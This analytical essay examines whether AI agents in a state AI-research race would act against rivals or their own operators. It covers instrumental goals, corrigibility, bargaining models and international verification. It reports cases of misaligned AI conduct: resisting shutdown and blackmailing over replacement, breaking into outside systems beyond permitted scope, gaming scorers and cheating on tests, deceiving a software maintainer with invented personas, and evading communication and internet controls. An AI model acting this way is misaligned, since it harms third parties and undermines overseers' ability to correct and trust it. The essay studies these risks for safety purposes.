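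Such a system might not stay loyal to its own country. Rendall and colleagues cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. In the example, a system that cared only about continuing its research might do better making a deal with the attackers than fighting them.

The rival would have trouble telling these cases apart. It would see its servers fail and might trace the attack to a government data centre, so it would probably assume the government had ordered the attack. The operators can learn more by telling the system to stop, although a disobedient system could pretend to comply.

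An AI seems more likely to take hostile action because it was ordered to, or because its task was carelessly described, than because it rebelled. The first two explanations require fewer assumptions, but a government that worries only about rebellion could overlook them.

### Four conditions

Whether an AI system would act against a rival on its own initiative depends on the kind of system. The argument that it would requires four conditions, and some ways of automating AI research meet none of them. For example, a program could search for better algorithms by proposing a change to the training code, testing it for ten minutes on a small model, keeping it if the score improves, and then starting again.

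| Condition | Narrow search over algorithms | Agent running a months-long project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A long planning horizon | No; it looks no further than the next test | Yes |
| Knowledge of the rival | No; a power cut and a cyberattack look the same | Probably, if it reads news or security logs |
| Means to act outside the project | No; it can only propose changes to code | Depends on its network access and permissions |
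| An objective without limits of scope | No; it scores one change at a time | Depends on its instructions and training |

If an attack took away half of this program's chips, the program would test half as many changes, but it has no plan for the attack to disrupt. It could still contribute to rapid self-improvement, since a better algorithm is just as useful whatever kind of system finds it.

The conclusions depend on different conditions. An AI would seek world domination only if its objective had no limits, but the system in the example had a reason to attack the servers even though it had a target and a deadline. It didn't need to know who the rival was, as long as it could identify the servers. It needed only a plan and network access to take over the university's chips.

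A state in a hurry would also have reasons to create these conditions. An agent is more useful if it can work for months, read new research online and obtain its own computing power. If the government also uses the agent to defend the data centre against the rival's hackers, the agent will learn about their methods and have tools to use against them.

### Would limited tasks help?

Bostrom doubts that giving AI systems tasks that end is a sufficient safeguard by itself. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specifications. Each check has less benefit than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the agent, it never has a reason to stop.

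Penalizing the research system for using resources would help. Suppose that reaching the target adds 1 to its score, and that every thousand extra chip-hours subtracts 0.001. If 10,000 chip-hours of testing would raise its confidence in the result from 99% to 99.5%, the tests would add 0.005 to its expected score and subtract 0.01, so it would stop at 99%. But the penalty has to cover everything the operators care about. A penalty on chip-hours alone wouldn't discourage the system from attacking a foreign server, because the attack would use very few chip-hours.

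Limited tasks also conflict with a racing government's aim of making AI as capable as possible as soon as possible. When one model reaches its target, the government will set a higher target for the next model. If the system keeps its memory and plans between tasks, a long series of limited goals could have much the same effect as a single unlimited goal.

### When aggression pays

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He thinks instrumental goals are less threatening in these systems than in an overwhelmingly powerful AI. Such systems are less likely to win and have less reason to try, because trying would mean giving up the benefits of cooperation.

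The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let q be the chance that aggression succeeds, S the value of success, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperating. Aggression pays if

qS + (1 − q)F > C

If S is 1 and F is 0, q must be greater than C. Before the cyberattack, cooperating gave the system an 80% chance of reaching its target, so aggression would have needed a better than 80% chance of working. After the attack, the best cooperative plan, asking for spare chips, has only a 60% chance, so the 75% chance from disabling the attackers' servers is enough. If the rival is about to destroy the project for good, C is close to 0 and even a plan that is unlikely to work looks worthwhile.

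Interference can therefore make a system more aggressive by lowering the value of cooperating. To raise that value, Shulman suggests that developers build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and that people credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as rewarding as successful aggression. A system's own government could make such a commitment by promising replacement chips or a later deadline, but the rival has little reason to offer either.

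*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) studies the same choice by applying a standard model of war to conflict between AI and humanity rather than between states. The two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1, and a war destroys a share d of it. If one side wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. With even odds and d at 20%, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both do better by splitting the pot equally.

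Peace can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot can give them both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war of this kind, and AI and people may analyse the same information differently.

Self-improvement causes another problem. Suppose that there are two rounds, and that whoever wins a war in the first also takes what remains of the pot in the second. People would win 90% of the time now, but only 10% of the time after the AI has improved itself. War now is worth 0.72 to them in each round, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot now and 0.28 later, because the AI could by then get 0.72 by fighting. That adds up to 1.28, so they prefer to fight now. The AI might offer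 to be generous later, but people would have no way to hold it to the promise. (The AI may foresee this and strike first.)

Goldstein thinks compromise would be especially hard over off-switches and an AI's right to improve itself, because any agreement about either changes the balance of power between the two sides. These are likely to be the main disagreements between operators and a disobedient system in an automated research project.

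His model requires an AI with goals of its own, the ability to reason about its opponent, and roughly human-level power. It doesn't describe an obedient system defending its state. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AGI systems basic private-law rights so that the systems gain more from trade with people than from violence, but accept that this wouldn't prevent every catastrophic conflict.

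### Useful goals and pursued goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual argument runs three claims together:

- Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The last claim requires showing that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking shows this.

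This is a strong objection to Turchin and Denkenberger, who describe an AI that seeks to dominate the world. It is a much weaker objection to the worry about sabotage, because a system could disable a foreign server while caring a good deal about human welfare, especially if its government had told it that the rival was dangerous.

Thorstad also argues that modern language models are less likely to misunderstand their instructions than the simple systems in older examples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task with a score to maximise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they could presumably have explained why break-ins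 are wrong.

A more fundamental objection is that AI systems may not pursue goals in the sense the argument requires. Many versions of the argument assume that a system chooses whichever action has the highest expected value, as in the calculations above. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that this may not be a good model of AI agents. A language model might instead follow habits from its training that vary with the situation. It might then have no stable goal to defend, and might resist shutdown only on some occasions.

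This makes a patient, long-term plot less likely, but inconsistent behaviour is also harder to predict. A state programme would push its systems towards pursuing goals more consistently. It would reward them for finishing long projects despite setbacks, and the systems best at getting round obstacles would get the highest scores.

### Corrigibility

The argument from instrumental goals explains why a system may not naturally let its operators correct it or shut it down. A system can't finish its task if it has been shut down. Bostrom's point about keeping one's current goals also implies that a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction.

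Adjusting the payoffs doesn't easily solve this. Suppose that finishing is worth 1 to the system and that it has an 80% chance of finishing. If being shut down is worth 0, the system has a reason to disable the switch, and if it is worth 1, the system has a reason to provoke its operators into shutting it down. At exactly 0.8, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to make sure that the next model has one.

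That last problem is especially serious in a self-improving loop, because corrigibility has to carry over to each new model. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI building a more capable successor would face the same control problem that people face. It would have to pass on its goals and be able to shut down a successor that failed its tests, even though the successor might be clever enough to prevent the shutdown.

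Developers could instead train systems to value human control for its own sake. If the training worked, a system would want its successor to be controllable too. Whether such training works reliably on systems much more capable than today's is one of the main open questions in AI safety.

### Loyal to one side

A state would want its AI system to obey its own officials and resist everyone else. These aims are compatible, since soldiers also obey their officers and fight the enemy.

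The system may not be able to tell who is giving an order. Hackers often steal passwords and pose as authorised users, so a system that obeys every shutdown command with the right credentials will sometimes obey a saboteur. If it questions suspicious commands instead, it will sometimes refuse a real one, such as a worried official's order for a sudden shutdown in the middle of the night, which could look like an attack. A hand-operated physical switch would avoid the problem, because the system wouldn't have to judge whether the order was genuine.

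Cyberattacks can also move faster than officials can respond, so a system that has to react within seconds will need standing permission to act from its operators. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a possible war between military AIs, which could escalate in minutes or even milliseconds, to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Even if a system would obey an order to stop, nobody would have time to give one.

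Training a system to resist a rival could also make it less obedient to its own state. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but also learned to value the keys themselves. The two goals led to similar behaviour during training, but when there were plenty of keys, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

Training a system to withstand sabotage could have the same effect. Suppose developers simulate thousands of attacks and reward the system for keeping the research going. If its operators never ask it to stop during these exercises, "keep going unless the operators say stop" and "keep going" earn the same reward, so the system could learn either. It would also get practice at making hidden backups, finding spare computing power and working around lost access, skills that would help it resist its operators.

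Developers could reduce this risk by including exercises in which a genuine order to stop arrives during an attack, and rewarding the system for obeying. Thorstad also expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations. So resistance training doesn't have to undermine corrigibility, but a government short of time might train mainly for the threat it feared most.

Even perfect corrigibility on both sides wouldn't guarantee peace, because obedient AI systems would help two governments sabotage each other's projects if the governments wanted to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning each system with its developers' aims isn't enough to prevent bargaining between the systems from failing catastrophically.

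The governments might also change their minds and agree to pause and let foreign inspectors into each other's data centres. A system that has learned to treat any halt that benefits the rival as sabotage might regard the inspectors as intruders and its own government's order to admit them as a forgery.

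## What do present AI systems do when something blocks their task?

No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI research system responds when a rival state sabotages its work. The closest evidence comes from agents that faced other obstacles: a task with no legitimate solution, a limit on where they could go, a person who rejected their code, or a planned shutdown. In 2026, agents in several of these situations attacked outsiders. Most of these cases come from hacking tests, in which attacking computers was the assigned work, so they are better evidence of what agents do at the limits of their permissions than of what an AI would do during ordinary research.

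### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

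Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out from its data how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They could have submitted the answers and got full marks. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in July, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted an employee there who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

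The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to computers and accounts | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully. If the table is roughly right, most of the agents were trying to get a passing score, and two thirds were also trying to get resources that might be useful later. The second motive is close to the instrumental goals described in the theory.

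The agents' reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as off-limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another refused to join. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

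This is good evidence that a system can attack a third party without being told to, because its task seems to require it. It's weaker evidence that a system would defy its operators. The agents broke a limit they had recognised, but nobody told them to stop, and some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

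The impossible tasks clearly contributed, but they don't explain everything. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that it was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend) as of security.

### When someone shut the agents out

Twice during the episode, someone took away access that the agents were using. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced a system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which erased their messages. It started new runs on 7 July, and within a day the new agents had built another channel. They had the same problem and the same tools as the earlier agents, so they could do this without remembering the old channel.

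The closest recorded case to interference by an opponent came on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining intruders. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that noticed. One considered getting new credentials but decided to wait, another waited because it thought the service was overloaded, and the third told the other agents that the access no longer worked. None of the three retaliated. This shows only that retaliation isn't automatic, since just three agents are quoted, most had stopped running the day before, and the one that blamed an overloaded service hadn't recognised an opponent.

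The agents also did little to protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure. This fits Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they were giving up little. If AI systems doing research in a state project behaved the same way, they would resist an attack on the shared project more than the shutdown of a single agent.

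All of these findings depend on records so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often accepted the agents' view of events uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### A person in the way

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models on a hacking challenge on simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

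Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't reliable rates because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

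This matters more to the question of interference than the number of actions does. A person knowingly blocked the agent's plan, and the agent responded by trying to deceive people, though nobody had told it to. It showed no apparent hostility toward the maintainer, who had only blocked its way to a solution.

Another possible explanation is a mistake in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't explain all of the misbehavior. The agent may also have thought that the people were part of the exercise, though AISI calls the evidence on this mixed. An agent that believes it is playing a hacker in a fictional world may lie to a fictional maintainer without being willing to lie to a real one. That would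 be somewhat reassuring about its motives, but the agent would still have lied to a real maintainer.

Misconfiguration played a bigger part in the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet. A system that is ordered to attack a practice network and reaches a real one may be obeying its orders as it understands them, so these breaches are weak evidence of disobedience. They are more relevant to a government that orders its AI to strike back at an intruder, because an obedient system can still hit the wrong target.

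### The same attack in a simulation

After its incident, AISI tested OpenAI models in a simulated version of the internet, where they could do no harm. Help Net Security reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The increase could reflect greater skill, because a more capable model would complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to try them. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models, so skill probably isn't the only reason.

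AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. Vague instructions therefore can't explain all of the behaviour, though clearer ones seem to have helped, since these attacks were only occasional.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The model looked for authority to act and accepted a very poor substitute, which is a different failure from secretly defying an operator. A government in a hurry could easily create the same situation by having a program answer its AI agents' requests at night.

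The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. A model might attack more freely because nobody would be hurt, or hold back because it expected someone to read the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models reason about how they will be graded.

OpenAI gives a more favourable account of the same model. In realistic browsing and office tasks, it found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as getting round controls or making unauthorised transactions. Both results could be right, because a model can become more careful with email and bank accounts while becoming more aggressive in a hacking challenge. A state project would probably use its agents for both kinds of work, so an average over all tasks could hide the behaviour that matters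 most in a conflict.

### What the testers had switched off

Companies usually release their models with cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking. In every case below, the testers had turned these off for at least some of the models because they wanted to measure the most the models could do.

| Case | Other protections | Limits in the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's July tests | The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet | Agents had to use one specified weakness |
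| AISI's live test | Internet access was on, and no monitor was built to watch the runs as they happened | The prompt named systems in and out of scope but gave no rules for using the internet |
| AISI's simulation | All targets were simulated | A later version limited the task to listed local systems |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the break-in as unsafe. That is plausible, and it makes an ordinary customer's agent much less likely to attempt such a break-in. But defending a network takes many of the same skills as attacking one, so a government that wanted its agents to fight off foreign hackers would have to switch off at least some of these safeguards. Its research agents would then be more like the tested models than the products.

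The filters also don't change what the system is trying to achieve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges both problems: its models were running under reduced safeguards, and they acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

### Shutdown and replacement

Resistance to shutdown would be more direct evidence about disobedience. The best-known experiments date from 2025 and used models now far behind the frontier.

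Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had models solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. The models were able to disable the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When o3 was instructed to allow itself to be shut down, it did so in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then explicitly instructed the models that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared.

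So o3 was probably trying to finish its task rather than to survive. It was originally told to solve all the problems, but not what to do if the computer was about to stop. The 79% is therefore mainly evidence about carelessly specified tasks. The 7% is more troubling because o3 was told to accept the shutdown, although this still conflicted with the instruction to complete the problems.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested how a model responds to the threat of being replaced. The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When it was also instructed not to endanger people or misuse personal information, it still tried to blackmail him in 37% of runs.

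The main rival explanation is that the model was role-playing. The scenario included a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have produced blackmail as the obvious next event in the story. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If those statements reflected what it believed, recognising a test made it behave better, and artificial tests may understate the danger. But a model playing a role might also write that the situation is real as part of the role.

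Clearer instructions reduced the bad behaviour in both experiments and in AISI's simulation. They eliminated it only in the maths test, where the only conflict was between two instructions and the researchers could say exactly which one took priority. A months-long research project would contain many such conflicts, and its operators couldn't foresee all of them.

### How often does this happen without encouragement?

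The best reason not to generalise from these cases is Hopman and colleagues' 2026 study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the operators wouldn't accept. The researchers put agents in realistic settings where they could preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals, and varied how much the agents stood to gain. The agents hardly ever schemed, even with strong incentives, but prompts written to make them more goal-directed could produce high rates of scheming.

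This counts against the idea that present agents have a hidden drive to survive or gain power in every task. It doesn't conflict much with the July incidents, because agents can be very bad at staying within limits without scheming. Most of the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people, and had no secret long-term aim.

Cheating is more common than scheming. AISI says a model has tried to cheat when it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve its goal. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested cheated at least sometimes. The models often failed to admit it, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

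Even if very few agents would attack an outsider on their own initiative, they could matter in a programme that runs thousands of copies. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 agents would include about ten attackers, and the others might follow them. At Hugging Face, a few agents found the way in, and over 90% of the 533 then active on the message board joined them. Testing agents in isolation would miss this, because most of those that took part might never have attacked anyone alone.

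### An experiment on rival interference

A direct test would give an agent a long research task in a closed simulation, such as improving a small model's score within two weeks. Halfway through, it would lose half its chips. The loss would be the same size every time, and only the cause and the operators' instructions would change:

| Version | Cause of the loss | Operators' instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
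| 1 | A hardware fault | None about the loss |
| 2 | The operators need the chips elsewhere | None beyond the explanation |
| 3 | A cyberattack by a rival state | None about the attack |
| 4 | A cyberattack by a rival state | Take no action outside the project's own systems |
| 5 | A cyberattack by a rival state | Disable the attacker's servers, followed a day later by an order to stop |

In every version, the agent could run fewer experiments, ask for spare chips, take over somebody else's, or act against the source of the loss, and the researchers would record which it did. Taking somebody else's chips after a hardware fault would show that the agent treats any shortage as a reason to break limits. More aggression in version 3 than in version 1 would show that a rival affects its behavior. Version 4 tests whether the agent obeys a clear prohibition, and version 5 tests whether an agent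 that has begun retaliating under orders will stop when told to.

A few additions would help separate the rival explanations. To test for pursuit of a score, the researchers could tell some agents that their result no longer counted and see whether the aggression disappeared. To test for role-play, they could replace the hostile state in some runs with a dull competitor, such as another university department. They should make the aggressive option technically easy, so that the results measure willingness rather than skill. They should also confirm beforehand that the agent can finish the task with the remaining chips, because an impossible task would bring back the problem that made the July cases hard to interpret.

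An agent may recognise that it is being tested, which is harder to deal with because the researchers can't let it attack a real state. They could vary how realistic the simulation is and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They couldn't rely on the agent's own claim that it believed the attack was real.

The experiment would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 5% rate of retaliation from a 10% rate would take about 435 runs of each version, all isolated from each other. AISI's live test had 122 runs across seven models. A second round could let the agents communicate, to test whether one agent's decision to retaliate spreads to the rest.

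## What could hold states back or make a state-run project safer?

With better tests, a government could learn how its own research agents behave, but not what a rival's agents are doing. Two governments that wanted to limit automated AI research would need some way to check on each other, because each would be giving up speed in exchange for the other's promise to do the same.

### What an agreement would have to check

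An agreement could limit the size of computing sites, the size of training runs, the share of computing power that goes to automated research, or the research itself. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not what its chips are running.

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see by themselves | What the host country would have to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large computing sites | Buildings, power supplies and many chip sales | A full count of chips, including those at small sites |
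| Large training runs | Perhaps a long, steady and very high use of power | Readings from meters or chips, and samples of the work to re-run |
| Share of computing power for automated research | Almost nothing | Records of every large job and what it was for |
| Research on particular methods | Almost nothing, unless somebody talks | Access to staff, code and experiment records |

Most work on verification has focused on sites and training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to locate computers, confirm that known computers aren't doing a large training run, and confirm that model test results are genuine. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left to future work how to detect forbidden uses of AI, including AI research that could trigger uncontrolled development.

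Researchers also disagree about where the limits should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only four set numerical limits. The ceilings on total training computation range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their peak speed, would reach the lower ceiling in about three days and the higher one in about eight years. Either ceiling could miss automated research, because it can make progress through thousands of small experiments. Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, at roughly that of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, which would catch more of this research.

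Limits on the research itself are the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers often need much larger tests to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and inspectors have a better chance of spotting those.

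Automating AI research would make it harder to monitor in some ways and easier in others. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to keep track of. AI systems that do research are harder to track, because anyone can copy them and small ones can run on consumer hardware. But inspectors could read everything an AI system writes, which few countries would let them do with a person's writing.

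Scher lists 28 methods that might help, some of them not ready for use. They include rewards for whistleblowers, with asylum for their families, and resident inspectors like those stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read a laboratory's code and report only whether it found a violation, provided that nobody could trick the system and it didn't try to sabotage the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets countries request an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has ever done so.

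Suppose an agreement let each country use at most 20% of its AI computing power for automated research. Inspectors would first need an accurate count of the chips. If they missed 5% of a million chips, 50,000 would be available for secret work. They would then have to work out which jobs on the declared chips were research, which could be hard because an agent writing training code for a new model may look much like one writing software for a bank.

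According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can already distinguish AI training from other computing when the cloud provider cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The software also wouldn't settle the 20% question, because much automated research consists of running models instead of training them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that companies may categorise their activities differently and have good reason to keep the figures secret, since competitors could use them to see how productive their research is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that unsafe research can run entirely on models the public never sees, so looking at a company's public products wouldn't help either.

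*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computation but probably could after five years of serious effort. In one design, special-purpose devices in each data centre would record what the chips did. Both countries would then use a jointly verified data centre to check the records without seeing the secrets in them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes the same case for tools that protect the secrets of states and firms.

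Harack and colleagues base their five-year estimate on cautious assumptions about the technology. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same systems. They are less cautious about how much effort will go into verification, which has barely begun. IFP estimates that about 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls even that number optimistic. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unless work on verification speeds up a great deal, the tools will arrive after the research they are meant to check.

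### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to damage a country's security. The problem is smaller if inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and if the technology isn't part of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and the economy wouldn't depend on an ASI that didn't exist yet.

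This fits a government that builds a giant new site only for ASI, but not one that turns existing data centres over to AI research, since automated research uses the same chips and buildings as commercial AI. Heavy use for research wouldn't look suspicious because, according to IFP, leading companies already use more of their computing power to develop their next models than to serve the public. These data centres are also part of the wider economy, so inspectors might see customers' data or military work.

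Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the need for very large sites. Automated research is a more immediate problem because copies of an AI researcher can already work in separate data centres.

An agreement could make the two kinds of work easier to tell apart by requiring all automated AI research to take place at declared sites that do nothing else. Inspectors could then examine those sites closely without seeing hospital records or military plans. They would still have to look for secret research elsewhere, but any they found would be a clear violation.

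Katzke and Futerman are more convincing when they argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the two middle cases, which would contradict their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too.

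Imperfect checks could work even if both states would prefer to race alone. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone was worth 4, joint restraint 3 and a joint race 2. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, after which both states race. Cheating is worth

4(1 − d) + 2d

which is less than 3 if d is above 0.5. Inspectors would have to catch only a little more than half of all cheats. But they would have to do it early enough for the other state to respond. In a strong feedback loop, a programme that stays hidden for a year might already be too far ahead to catch.

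### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Washington in September 2026, where Xi said that AI should always be "under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that the White House afterwards announced a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a separate channel for AI incidents.

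Harack and colleagues say that, within political limits, states can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, so these agreements are realistic first steps. An incident channel could be especially useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers without orders. The first country's government could explain this before the other side mistook the break-in for an attack, though the other side would still have to believe it. Neither sharing knowledge nor opening an incident channel limits anyone's research. Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

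The two leaders met again in China in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to always involve people in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Even a written agreement would do little to reduce the risk of rapid self-improvement, because a government could keep people in charge of every missile while leaving all of its AI research to AI. The promise would also be hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work.

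On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that needed careful management. For now, his opposition appears to rule out a treaty with an international inspectorate. It leaves some room for a deal between two governments, and Trump has shown that he will at least talk to Xi about AI.

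IFP suggests using the talks to prepare for a deal that neither side wants yet. The two countries could draft guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and discuss which verification tools each would accept. American and Chinese companies both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, which is a modest precedent. Five years of technical work would outlast Trump's term, so his opposition is a weak reason not to start.

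### Pauses by the developers

AI companies have already slowed down without a treaty. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any tests and uses that gave them tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). ABC News reports that Amodei also announced a precautionary slowdown that month.

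These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer can stop training quickly, even at great expense, but they offer little evidence that a slowdown could last or that competitors would join one. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop after its own systems misbehaved, and the August pause was short. AI may also continue to do research while training is paused, and OpenAI's researchers have relied more on agents since August.

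In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP examined their reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to fully automating AI research. It found it harder to measure how dangerous that would be and whether pacing is the right response.

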